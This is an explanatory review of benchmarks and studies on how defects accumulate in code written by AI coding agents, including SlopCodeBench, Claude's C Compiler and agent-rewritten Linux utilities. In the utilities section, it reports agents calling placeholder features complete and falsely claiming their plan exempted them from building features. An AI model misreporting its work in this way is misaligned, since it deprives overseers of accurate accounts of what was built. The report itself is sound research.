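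A repaired mistake no longer seemed to affect later work. In the five models studied most closely, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair, about as often as after correct work. After an unsuccessful repair, it failed 23% to 31% of the time. Successful repairs are probably more common in easier parts of a project, so some of this difference may come from the difficulty of the requests.

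When GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 also received the names of the failing tests, they repaired about 47% of their misses in one attempt, up from 30%. Without the names, they needed about three attempts to repair that many, and after eight they had still repaired less than 60%. For the remaining misses, the agent probably couldn't work out what the specification required, or couldn't build it.

In this experiment, the message came from held-out tests that check every requirement so far. A team that hands over a large program has no such tests unless it writes them. The agents were poor substitutes for the tests because they judged correctly whether an implementation worked only 53% of the time. The message still helps if it is sometimes wrong. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one in ten correct submissions, completion fell by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of the correct submissions removed most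 of the gain.

### Small projects, fixed tests and short chains

Most of the projects were small. At the start of its first chain, the median project had 424 lines of code, and the largest had about 34,000. An agent can read a 424-line project in full before each request, but not a program of several hundred thousand lines. Compounding could be worse in large programs, because the agent is less likely to come across an earlier mistake. It could also be weaker, because a new request is less likely to depend on any particular mistake.

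Some of the recorded failures aren't the agent's fault. A language model labelled the likely cause of each of the 4,787 failures, and a second one checked 1,733 of them by running the code. It classified 795, about 17% of all failures, as cases where a held-out test was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. However, another model or another attempt had completed the same request in 96% of the 4,787 cases, so most of the requests were possible. The tests also cover only part of a program's behaviour, so the agents probably made other mistakes that BOBA-Bench doesn't count.

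Twenty requests are also few compared with the number a real project receives, and they don't each depend on the one before. Cuadron and Gupta traced which requests used functions, classes or files that earlier ones had introduced, and found that the longest sequence of these dependencies in a typical chain had only six links.

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer sequence of 100 changes to a web server program, which reaches up to 6,000 lines. But according to Cuadron and Gupta, the benchmark stops at the agent's first failure, so it can measure how long an agent goes without a mistake but not how quickly further mistakes follow.

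## SlopCodeBench: how agents' code changes as they extend it

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has an agent design a program itself and then extend it, so the agent must build on its own early decisions. In BOBA-Bench, developers had already designed each project, and most requests were small. SlopCodeBench contains 36 problems with a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. The agent starts with an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new specification and the code it left at the previous one, but not the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's outward behaviour, and the agent never sees the tests or their results.

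One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to find text patterns in Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++. The third requires searches by code structure, where a placeholder in the pattern can stand for any expression, so the tool has to parse each language instead of treating files as plain text. The fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scattered Python-specific code through its first version has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. If the agent had put everything language-specific behind a common interface, each new language would be a fairly small addition.

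### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline in the code. The first, structural erosion, is based on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is the number of independent paths through a function. It equals the number of branch points, such as ifs and loops, plus one. Each function gets a "mass" that combines its complexity with its number of source lines (SLOC):

mass = CC × √SLOC

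Erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and ten 25-line functions with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 50%. If the agent splits the large function into four functions with five or fewer branch points each, erosion drops to zero, although the program still has the same branches.

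The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In a command-line tool written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced Python's standard code for reading command-line options with its own loop, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches.

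For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code was twice as eroded (0.68 against 0.34) and 2.3 times as verbose (0.44 against 0.19). Its erosion also grew about five times as much per checkpoint as the human projects' erosion did between sampled versions. This comparison of rates is rough because a checkpoint can add a major feature to a small, new program, while many of the human projects were large and mature, so a few edits hardly change their averages. Verbosity rose over time in 68% of the human projects too.

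A high score isn't always a sign of bad code, either. The AI library transformers scores 0.45 for verbosity, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

### Correctness and newer models

No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. The best of the 15 models in the original study, GPT-5.5, passed all tests at 14.8% of checkpoints (29 of 196), counting tests carried over from earlier checkpoints. Without those older tests, it passed at 28.1% (55 checkpoints). So at 26 checkpoints, the new features passed all their tests but at least one test from an earlier checkpoint failed. A user who tried only the latest feature would have missed these defects.

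Across models, the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests, which cover behaviour the specification states or shows, fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The average cost per checkpoint rose 2.2-fold. Worse code may be one reason, but later checkpoints may also be harder, and a run that crashes scores zero on all its remaining checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test agents on later checkpoints starting from well-structured code, so we don't know how much each factor contributed.

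Newer models have hardly improved the strict score. The table is based on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard from November 2026, which lists some models at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Model and effort | All tests passed | Core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
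| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

GPT-6 Astra's best result is only three checkpoints above GPT-5.5's, which could be due to chance. More effort made GPT-6 Astra's and Opus 5.5's code tidier but cost three to four times as much, and Opus 5.5 passed slightly fewer checkpoints with it.

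A model that passes every hidden test on 15 of the 17 projects in Zero2Repo does surprisingly badly here. One reason may be that SlopCodeBench requires agents to infer edge cases the specification doesn't mention. Some failures may therefore be wrong guesses about what the test writers wanted rather than mistakes most users would recognise. The strict score also hides a good deal of working code. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), four cheaper models passed between 67% and 78% of the hidden tests at the final checkpoint.

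### Does worse structure cause more defects?

The evidence so far gives little support for the idea that erosion makes hidden defects grow faster than code, at least in small programs. The idea is plausible, though, because if each extension makes a function longer and more tangled, the next change is more likely to break something and tests have more paths to cover.

Orlanski and colleagues checked whether erosion at one checkpoint predicted the pass rate at the next, and found practically no correlation (−0.018). The number of lines was a somewhat better predictor (−0.212), but it accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Programs also tend to be longer at later checkpoints, which may be harder anyway. The number of lines predicted the next checkpoint's cost much better than its pass rate (0.502).

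A correlation this weak could hide a real effect if, for example, harder problems led to both tidier code and more failures. Chapados and colleagues tested the effect directly by changing the code's structure. After every edit, they sent the agent a list of the functions it had just changed that had a complexity above 6, and asked it to simplify them. A control group received messages equally often, but with general advice on writing clear code instead of measurements.

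In the control group, average erosion at the end ranged from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. With the complexity reports, no model's average rose above 0.022 at any of the checkpoints. The share of hidden tests passed changed by only 0.3 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 1.8, so removing nearly all the erosion probably didn't prevent many defects.

Much of the improvement came from splitting functions, as in the invented example above. When Chapados and colleagues merged each helper function that was called from only one place back into its caller, most of the difference in erosion disappeared. But three of the four models also reduced the total number of branches by 14% to 16%, so their programs became somewhat simpler.

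Chapados and colleagues suggest two reasons why this didn't help. Many failures come from misread specifications and missed edge cases, which can occur even in simple code. And the benefits of good structure may appear only in much larger programs or after many more changes.

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested larger programs, from about 26,000 to 137,000 lines. Trivedi and Schmitt made two versions of each of six projects, one cleaner and one messier, that behaved the same. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt the same 33 tasks on both. The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure cleanliness, so they had no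 commercial reason to want equal pass rates.

Messy code therefore seems to make agents work harder before it makes their code less correct. An agent with a fixed budget would have less left for testing, which could eventually leave more hidden defects. Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment would miss some of these defects, because each task was a single change and the hidden tests didn't check whether the agent had broken unrelated features. Such breakage was common in BOBA-Bench.

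### Prompts and repeated feedback

Asking agents for better code at the start of each checkpoint improved its quality, but the code usually still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. One prompt from Orlanski and colleagues told agents to avoid very large functions, needless checks and other bad habits. It cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, but the share of checkpoints where GPT-5.5 passed all tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.4 was an exception to the decline, since its code improved over time with this prompt. Across the models and prompts tested, cost rose by about 12%.

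The complexity reports worked better because they arrived after every edit and named particular functions. For Claude Haiku 5.5, even the general advice, when repeated after every edit, reduced erosion by 0.38 compared with no message. The decline in structure is therefore easy to avoid, though avoiding it has not yet produced more correct programs.

### What padding does to defect density

Verbosity gives a rough idea of how much padding lowers the number of defects per line in agents' code. On average, 81 of every 100 lines in the human projects were neither duplicated nor flagged as wasteful, compared with 56 in the agents' code. If humans and agents made the same number of mistakes per non-redundant line, the agents' code would have 31% fewer defects per KLOC than the human code.

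Verbosity grows as the agent extends the program, so it also affects the scaling exponent. It rose by an average of 1.44 percentage points per checkpoint, or about 10 points over a problem with eight checkpoints. If verbosity rises from 39% to 49% while a program grows to five times its original length, the non-redundant part grows only 4.2-fold. If defects grow in proportion to that part, the exponent measured against all lines is 0.89 instead of 1.

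These calculations treat redundant lines as free of defects, which they aren't. An agent that copies a faulty block three times adds three more defects, and someone who repairs one copy may not know about the others. Most of the growth in verbosity came from duplication, so some of the extra lines probably added defects.

The size of the distortion also depends on the model. At its highest effort, GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is 0.16, slightly below the human average, so padding would no longer make its defect density look better than a human's. A newer model could have more defects per line than an older one only because it writes more concisely.

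### Decaying structure and buildable code

Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' code was nearly as good a base for further work as developers' code, provided it had passed every test so far. Few SlopCodeBench programs would meet that condition, so the finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the decline in SlopCodeBench. In half of the problems, even GPT-5.5 never produced a version that passed all the tests. It was then extending code that contained mistakes as well as long functions, and the mistakes may have caused most of the decline.

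*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once on code with the developers' earlier changes and once on code with the agents' own. They solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks on their own code, but two thirds of those starting points already failed an earlier test. Where the code passed all earlier tests and didn't already solve the next task, agents solved 2.7 points more tasks on their own code, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 6.1. This agrees with BOBA-Bench's finding that unnoticed mistakes matter more than the way agents write code.

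The size of the changes also differs. The typical developer change was 17 lines in Pan and colleagues' tasks and 73 in BOBA-Bench. Late in a SlopCodeBench problem, agents changed the equivalent of about 30% of the program at each checkpoint. An agent can add 17 lines to a badly organised program without touching most of it, but replacing text search with structural search affects nearly every part.

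The small tasks also came from the projects' real histories, so they suited designs that the developers had chosen and kept building on. A SlopCodeBench agent has to extend its own design, which may not accommodate the next requirement. Passing every current test is little evidence that it will, and neither BOBA-Bench nor Pan and colleagues' experiment measures this risk.

Differences between models explain less. Cuadron and Gupta mostly tested newer models than Orlanski and colleagues did, but several of the newer ones, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, do at most slightly better than GPT-5.5 on SlopCodeBench's strict score.

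## Claude's C compiler: the defects found in 100,000 lines

Most of the programs in these benchmarks are small, and each has a limited number of hidden tests. Claude's C Compiler (CCC), which AI agents wrote in early 2026, has about 100,000 lines. Outsiders can test it on as many programs as they like, because tools can generate random C programs and existing compilers show what those programs should do. Such tests exposed only 11 defects, but these caused a great many failures.

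### How the agents built it

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler in two weeks. The agents worked in parallel without internet access, and their nearly 2,000 sessions cost just under $20,000. Carlini specified a few aspects of the design and spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback.

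The compiler is written in Rust and can build Linux kernel 6.9 for three processor families. It can also build the databases PostgreSQL, SQLite and Redis and the video software FFmpeg. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture tests" of the open-source compiler GCC.

The kernel was harder for the agents than the test suites, because it is one giant task. All 16 agents ran into the same defect, repaired it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with CCC. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files CCC had compiled, and an agent could narrow it down. Even after this worked, some pairs of files failed when CCC compiled both, but worked when it compiled only one of them. As in SpecBench, testing the pieces separately missed some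 failures.

Carlini lists several gaps in CCC. It can't produce compact enough code for the 16-bit mode in which x86 processors start up, so it calls GCC for that part. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. CCC can't build every project, and the programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisation switched off.

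Near the end of the project, new features and repairs frequently broke working code. Carlini added automatic tests of every change, with stricter rules to stop agents from breaking existing code, but still couldn't close several of the compiler's gaps. Changes may well become riskier as a program grows, but Carlini doesn't report how often this breakage happened, and the features left until last were probably also the hardest.

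### Testing a compiler with random programs

Miscompilations, the wrong translations that Lebar looked for in LLVM, are hard to notice. The compiler gives no warning, and a programmer who gets a wrong answer will usually look for the mistake in their own code.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes differential testing, a way to detect miscompilations without knowing the right answer in advance. A tool called Csmith writes a random C program that prints a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The tester compiles this program with several compilers and runs each version. All the versions should print the same number, so if one differs from the rest, the compiler that produced it is probably wrong.

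Each random program must have only one correct result. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest possible signed integer, and two correct compilers may handle them differently. Csmith avoids many of these by adding checks to the programs it writes. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes a newer generator. YARPGen calculates the values in a program while writing it, so if an addition would overflow, for example, it can turn it into a subtraction.

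The first results, in a report on CCC's GitHub page, showed that CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr (2026), whose research group made both generators, then investigated how wrong the compiler was. For each YARPGen program that CCC miscompiled, Regehr used another tool to cut it down to a few lines that still failed. OpenAI's coding agent Codex then repaired the defect, guided only by the reduced program and two good compilers for comparison.

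After 11 repairs, CCC compiled about 200,000 new YARPGen programs overnight without a miscompilation. Regehr then switched to Csmith and found no miscompilations in about 200,000 more programs.

CCC had originally failed more often on Csmith's programs than on YARPGen's, but Regehr found all 11 defects with YARPGen. Since the Csmith run was clean after the repairs, the same defects probably caused most or all of Csmith's 14 failures, although some of Codex's repairs included other changes. The clean run also makes it unlikely that Codex merely added special cases for the reduced programs. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, automated a similar cycle of testing and repair for Axon, another agent-written compiler, and also found no evidence of reward hacking in the repairs.

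### What the defects were

One of the 11 defects could make a program take the wrong branch. In C, converting a larger integer to an 8-bit one keeps only the lowest 8 bits, so 256 becomes 0. CCC ignored such conversions when it evaluated a condition before the program ran. It could therefore treat a condition as 256, which C counts as true, when the correct value was 0, which C counts as false.

Another defect affected division by a fixed number, which compilers often replace with a faster calculation. One of CCC's shortcuts works only for numbers that fit in a signed 32-bit integer, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. CCC also used it for many unsigned 32-bit integers, which can be about twice as large. A reduced program in Regehr's post divides 3,357,492,005 by 3, the kind of calculation this defect can get wrong.

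Ten of the 11 defects involved the size or sign of integers. Regehr calls them "surface-level bugs" that a serious compiler would not have, the kind people make if they write a C compiler without reading the standard carefully. Regehr's group doesn't recall finding any like them in GCC, and found perhaps one or two in Clang when it was very new.

That may be a little harsh, because Yang and colleagues describe similar mistakes in serious compilers. One version of GCC treated an unsigned number as signed when it merged one function into another. CompCert, whose core has a mathematical proof of correctness, had six similar defects in the part the proof didn't cover. But a tester had to search much harder for such mistakes in these compilers than in CCC.

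### Few defects, many failures

The eleven defects found in CCC's 100,000 lines made it miscompile about one Csmith program in seven, even though they amount to only 0.11 defects per thousand lines. If the defects were equally common and independent, each would need to affect only about 1.3% of programs to produce that failure rate.

In practice, some defects are far more common than others. In *Taming Compiler Fuzzers*, Chen, Groce and colleagues ran Csmith on GCC 4.3.0 for a few days and collected 1,298 programs that GCC miscompiled, which they traced to 35 defects. A further 2,501 programs crashed GCC because of 11 defects. Some defects turned up thousands of times more often than others. *Fuzzers Need Taming*, a blog post about the research, adds that even surprisingly long runs include defects that only one program triggers.

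Yang and colleagues had separately measured how often the same version of GCC miscompiled Csmith's programs, which allows a rough comparison with CCC:

| Compiler | Known defects behind miscompilations | Csmith programs miscompiled |
|---|---|---|
| CCC | 11 | 13.9% |
| GCC 4.3.0 | 35 | 0.038% |

CCC had less than a third as many known defects but failed roughly 370 times as often. The exact ratio is uncertain because CCC's failure rate, estimated from a sample of 101 programs, could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. The searches also differed in length and settings, but these differences are much too small to explain the gap.

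A compiler's failure rate can also change abruptly from one release to the next. LLVM miscompiled 0.94% of Csmith's programs in version 2.3, 7.5% in version 2.4 and 0.18% in version 2.5. The developers probably introduced one or more defects that many programs triggered, then fixed them by version 2.5, since the number of defects is very unlikely to have risen eightfold and then fallen 40-fold.

Suppose a program has one common defect that makes 10% of tests fail and 100 rare defects that each make 0.001% of tests fail.

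| Version of the program | Defects | Tests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 101 | 10.1% |
| With 100 more rare defects | 201 | 10.2% |
| With one more common defect | 102 | 19.1% |
| With the common defect repaired | 100 | 0.1% |

As a program grows, its number of defects can double with hardly any change in the failure rate if the new defects are all rare. A single common defect can nearly double the failure rate while adding only 1% to the number of defects. So a flat failure rate would not show that the number of hidden defects had stopped growing, and the rising failure rate in SpecBench doesn't prove that defects per line increase.

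The defect count also depends on how repairs are grouped. Four of Codex's 11 repairs were to steps that replace 64-bit operations with shorter ones. Two others corrected the use of the same function, which sometimes returned the size CCC used to store a value rather than the value's type in C. Counting each of these groups as one misunderstanding would give 7 defects instead of 11.

### Defects that random programs don't reach

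The rate of 0.11 defects per thousand lines is a minimum, because the generators test only part of what a compiler does. The 2011 version of Csmith never used strings, floating-point numbers or functions that call themselves. Both generators also write only valid programs, so they can't test whether a compiler rejects invalid ones.

Claude's C Compiler (CCC) often fails to flag faulty programs. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* describes six deliberately faulty programs, four of which CCC compiled without an error or warning. GCC rejected two of those four, including one that passed too many arguments to a function, and gave warnings about the other two. The tester also found that CCC handled valid programs well, including those with unusual floating-point values and newer C features.

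Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports the same weakness and suggests that it comes from the training data, which consists mostly of code that compiles. The project's goals may explain it more simply. An agent can build Linux, SQLite and FFmpeg with a compiler that never rejects anything, because their source code is already valid.

Other defects appeared as soon as people used CCC on their own machines. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that the example in CCC's instructions, a program that prints "Hello world", failed to compile on new installations of two common versions of Linux. CCC didn't look in the right places for two standard files.

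When the same tester tried to build the Linux kernel, CCC compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but linking them failed with about 40,784 error messages. These followed just two patterns, so a couple of defects may have caused all of them. Carlini had built the kernel successfully using GCC's assembler and linker, which may explain the different result.

In a speed test of SQLite, the version built with CCC took 2 hours and 6 minutes, while the version built with GCC without optimisation took 10.3 seconds. Both returned the same results. One query, which looked for values in one table that were missing from another, took 98% of the CCC version's time. *CCC vs GCC* attributes this mainly to the CCC version constantly copying values to and from memory, which makes each of roughly a billion steps about four times slower.

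That explanation doesn't work, because repeating a step that takes four times as long makes the whole query only four times slower. GCC's version also finished the query in 0.047 seconds, which is too fast for a billion steps. The two versions probably searched the tables in different ways, possibly because of an undiscovered miscompilation. Differential testing that compares only outputs would miss such a defect, since the answers were correct.

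Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a joke article with real measurements, tested eight C programs from a standard processor benchmark. The programs lost more than 70% of their speed on average when compiled with CCC. One crashed every time on an Arm processor but completed some runs on x86. None of the 11 repairs changed Arm-specific code, so Regehr's tests may not have covered that part of the compiler.

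Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, predicted that CCC wouldn't work well beyond its test suite, because several design choices seemed aimed at passing tests. Lattner, who helped create LLVM and Clang, was otherwise impressed by the compiler. The "Hello world" failure and the acceptance of invalid code fit Lattner's prediction. Regehr's results count against it for valid programs that mostly do integer arithmetic, where 11 repairs were enough to stop the failures. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the design was too specialised for repairs to achieve this.

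### What one compiler can't show about size

CCC is a single program, so it gives only one point on the curve D = aL^b, and any value of b can fit one point. If defects grow in proportion to code (b = 1), a similar program of a million lines would have about 110 defects of the kind Regehr found. If b is 1.5, it would have about 350.

The size of CCC is uncertain. Shape of Code gives it as 106,000 lines in 351 files but also reports an average of 531 lines per file, which would make about 186,000 lines. The larger figure may include comments and blank lines. Using it would reduce the defect density from 0.11 to 0.06 per thousand lines.

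Comparing CCC with a larger compiler doesn't help much in showing how defects scale with size. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes a C compiler of about 220,000 lines of Rust that agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote in 123 hours. It passed 93 of 100 Csmith tests, and the other seven programs timed out with both this compiler and the reference compiler. The larger compiler therefore had fewer failures than CCC, but a different model wrote it and the agents were organised differently. The researchers also ran the same 100 programs on three successive versions, so the agents may already have fixed some of the defects those programs exposed.

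Earlier versions of CCC would make a better comparison. Anthropic released every stage of the code, so someone could run the same generators on several earlier versions, repair each one until the failures stopped, and count the repairs. The earlier versions are less finished as well as smaller, but the same model wrote all of them for the same purpose.

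## Ten Linux utilities rewritten by agents and tested with random input

To measure how defects change with size, researchers need several programs of different sizes built the same way. In 2026, a research group with a long history of testing Unix software had agents rewrite ten standard Linux utilities and compared the rewrites with the human-written originals. The rewrites range from 412 lines (tac, which prints a file's lines in reverse order) to 19,582 (less, which displays text one screen at a time). They had fewer crashes and hangs than the originals, and the large rewrites had fewer per line than the small ones. But some of the larger rewrites lacked features described in their manuals, which the agents had missed in their own tests and repeated audits.

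### A five-stage workflow

The agents ran in Claude Code and wrote in C, using each program's official documentation as the specification. The documentation for grep, a text search tool, is about 17 pages long, while make, which builds software from source code, has a separate manual.

In the first stage, an agent turned the documentation into a checklist of features and a set of tests. In the second it planned the program, and in the third it wrote the code and ran the tests. In the fourth, an agent that hadn't written the code compared the program with the documentation. It could accept the program, send it back for repairs or refer an unclear requirement to a person. In the fifth, another fresh agent looked for security flaws and other coding mistakes. Each repaired program went through the fourth stage again before its next audit. This continued until an audit found nothing of high or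 medium severity, up to 20 audits.

The agents could use tools that detect invalid memory access while a program runs, but they couldn't fuzz their own code, because the researchers reserved fuzzing for the final evaluation. They also couldn't read or run the original programs. When the documentation and the original project's tests didn't settle a question, a person could run the original and decide. The agents therefore had much more supervision than those in SpecBench or BOBA-Bench.

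### Crashes and hangs

The researchers fuzzed both versions of the programs using two methods. The older method feeds a program random characters. They generated 4,280 such inputs, from under 1 KB to 100 MB, and switched the program's options on and off at random. The newer method uses AFL++, a tool that starts from sample inputs, changes them at random and keeps the changes that make the program run new parts of its code. AFL++ couldn't test the utility `less`, which needs a terminal.

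A program failed only if it crashed or hung. This is a weaker oracle than the one for Claude's C compiler, where other compilers supplied the right answers. The researchers traced each failure to a mistake in the code and merged failures with the same cause, so their counts are close to counts of defects. (Two of the crashes in the file transfer program tnftp do come from the same mistake, reached in different ways.)

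The tests found 24 defects, 19 in the human-written versions and 5 in the agents'. The paper doesn't report defect densities, but dividing by its line counts gives 0.27 defects per thousand lines for the human versions (71,578 lines) and 0.08 for the agents' (65,970 lines).

Nine of the 24 defects are in shared libraries rather than in the utilities themselves. Six of these involve the GNU library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Each consecutive plus sign in a pattern can double the memory the library needs, and 27 can take more than 100 GB. The line counts exclude these libraries, so it makes sense to exclude their defects too. That leaves 13 defects in the human versions and 2 in the agents' versions, or 0.18 and 0.03 per thousand lines of code.

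One of the agents' two remaining defects is debatable. Their version of the calculator dc hung while raising one enormous number to the power of another, but the human version does the same, and both would eventually finish if they had enough memory. The other is a real weakness in ptx, which lists every word in a text with its context. The agents' version rescans the surrounding text for every word, so it took more than 10 minutes to process a 2.6 MB file without line breaks.

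### Density in small and large programs

The four largest programs are less, make, the command shell dash and tnftp. They contain 84% of the agents' code but only one of the five defects.

| | Lines | Defects | Per KLOC | Defects outside libraries | Per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, four largest | 55,648 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents, six smallest | 10,322 | 4 | 0.39 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Humans, same four | 52,843 | 13 | 0.25 | 11 | 0.21 |
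| Humans, same six | 18,735 | 6 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.11 |

Of the evidence on agent-written programs, this is the clearest sign that defect density doesn't rise with size, but it rests on very few defects. If density were constant and the five defects were independent, the chance of finding at most one of them in the four largest programs would be about 1 in 380. However, two of the five come from the same regular-expression library, so they may not be independent. Counting only the two defects in the agents' own code, both of which are in small programs, the chance is about 1 in 40. If the hang in dc doesn't count as a defect, it is about 1 in 6.

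In the human-written versions, the direction of the trend depends on whether library defects are counted. Defect density is lower in the large programs than in the small ones when they are included, but about twice as high when they are excluded.

The agents' small programs are also unusually short, which raises their defect density. The agents' version of `cat`, which prints files, has 439 lines, compared with 1,583 in the original, while their versions of `less` and `dash` are longer than the originals. If the agents' defects are divided by the length of the human versions, the density is 11 times as high in the six small programs as in the four large ones, instead of 22 times.

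Another possible explanation is that random input doesn't get far into complicated programs. Miller, Zhang and Heymann recall that when they sent random data to graphical programs, most of it never got past the code that reads incoming messages, and that they found more bugs as they made the input more like real use (*The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, 2021). A large program such as make could also reject most random input early. But the same fuzzers found 13 defects in the human versions of the four largest programs, so they reached a good deal of the code.

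### Why the agents' programs crashed less

Some of the difference comes from better design. The original `make` crashes if a macro (a named piece of text that `make` substitutes) indirectly refers to itself, because it keeps expanding the macro until it runs out of memory for nested calls. The agents' version limits how deeply macros can expand and reports an error. Their version of `less` avoids three memory errors in the original by organising its data differently.

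In other cases, the agents' program avoids a crash by doing less. One crash in the original dash occurs only when there is a command inside the marker that ends a block of input. The agents' dash doesn't support this and reports a syntax error. Their tnftp never sets a locale (the user's language and character encoding), which avoids a crash involving international characters but also makes it silently discard any non-ASCII characters typed at its prompt. A low crash count can therefore be partly due to missing behaviour.

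The security audits probably mattered most, because they looked for the same kinds of mistake as the fuzzers. In less, they found arithmetic overflows, reads outside the program's memory and more than 200 uses of memory that the program had never set. In dash, they found an infinite loop triggered by a syntax error. The agents had therefore made many such mistakes, and the low density reflects only what remained after many audits. The researchers didn't audit the human-written programs in the same way, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether agents or people make fewer mistakes in the first place.

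Hangs were a larger share of the agents' defects (3 of 5) than of the humans' (4 of 19). Preventing memory errors doesn't prevent a program from running forever. Miller and colleagues had earlier fuzzed 14 basic utilities rewritten in Rust, a language designed to prevent such errors, and 3 of them hung, compared with only one of the standard versions.

### Options that do nothing

The agents' version of `less` accepted eleven command-line options that had no effect. The program read and stored each option, but no other code used it. These defects remained after four rounds of audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the agents' tests checked only that a program accepted an option, not that the option changed anything. The agents had also planned a form of scrolling that several documented options needed, but never built it.

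These eleven options are more than twice as many as all the crash and hang defects in the ten agent-written programs. Fuzzing that checks only for crashes and hangs can't detect them, because `less` runs normally and ignores what the user asked for.

The problem was worse in make. It passed all the agents' tests and went through more than 20 audits against the documentation, but could initially build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried it on the Linux kernel in three configurations and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL, SQLite and FFmpeg. Adding the missing features and fixing the incomplete ones took about another week.

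Grep, a smaller program, had a similar gap. An option described in its manual was missing through four audits, and neither the agents' tests nor the original project's tests detected the omission. The agents' progress reports didn't help, because the agents sometimes called a feature complete when they had written only a placeholder. They also claimed that the plan exempted them from building certain features when it didn't.

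People make this kind of mistake too, and it can be serious. Ubuntu 25.10 came with a Rust version of `date`, which normally prints the current time. Its `-r` option should print the time a file was last changed. According to OSTechNix, the program accepted the option, but the developers hadn't connected it to any code. Ubuntu's automatic updater used the option to work out how long ago it had last run. Rainer-Harbach (2025) reported in *Unattended upgrades broken in 25.10 due to Rust coreutils date bug* that the result was always zero, so automatic upgrades never ran. Nothing crashed, and no error message appeared.

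### Why tests and audits miss missing behaviour

A tester has to know a program's rules to notice when it breaks one. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break a program's implicit rules and rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. The experiment used 21 known bugs from SQLite and three libraries that handle images or compress data. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the results for one model, Claude Mythos 5. When the model had only the source code, fuzzing with its help found none of the bugs, and its code review found 11. When the researchers also told it which rule the code should follow, fuzzing found 1 and code review found 20.

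The agents that audited `less` and `make` had the rules in the manuals, but Anthropic's model had to check them one at a time, and a manual contains many. This may be why an agent can find a subtle bug when told what to look for but overlook an option that does nothing.

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents turn a specification into tests. They wrote a detailed specification for each of 165 programs from ProgramBench and made faulty versions of the programs, each breaking a single requirement. An agent saw only the specification and had to write tests that would expose the faulty versions.

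| Model | Faulty versions its tests caught | Reference tests its own program passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 66.8% |

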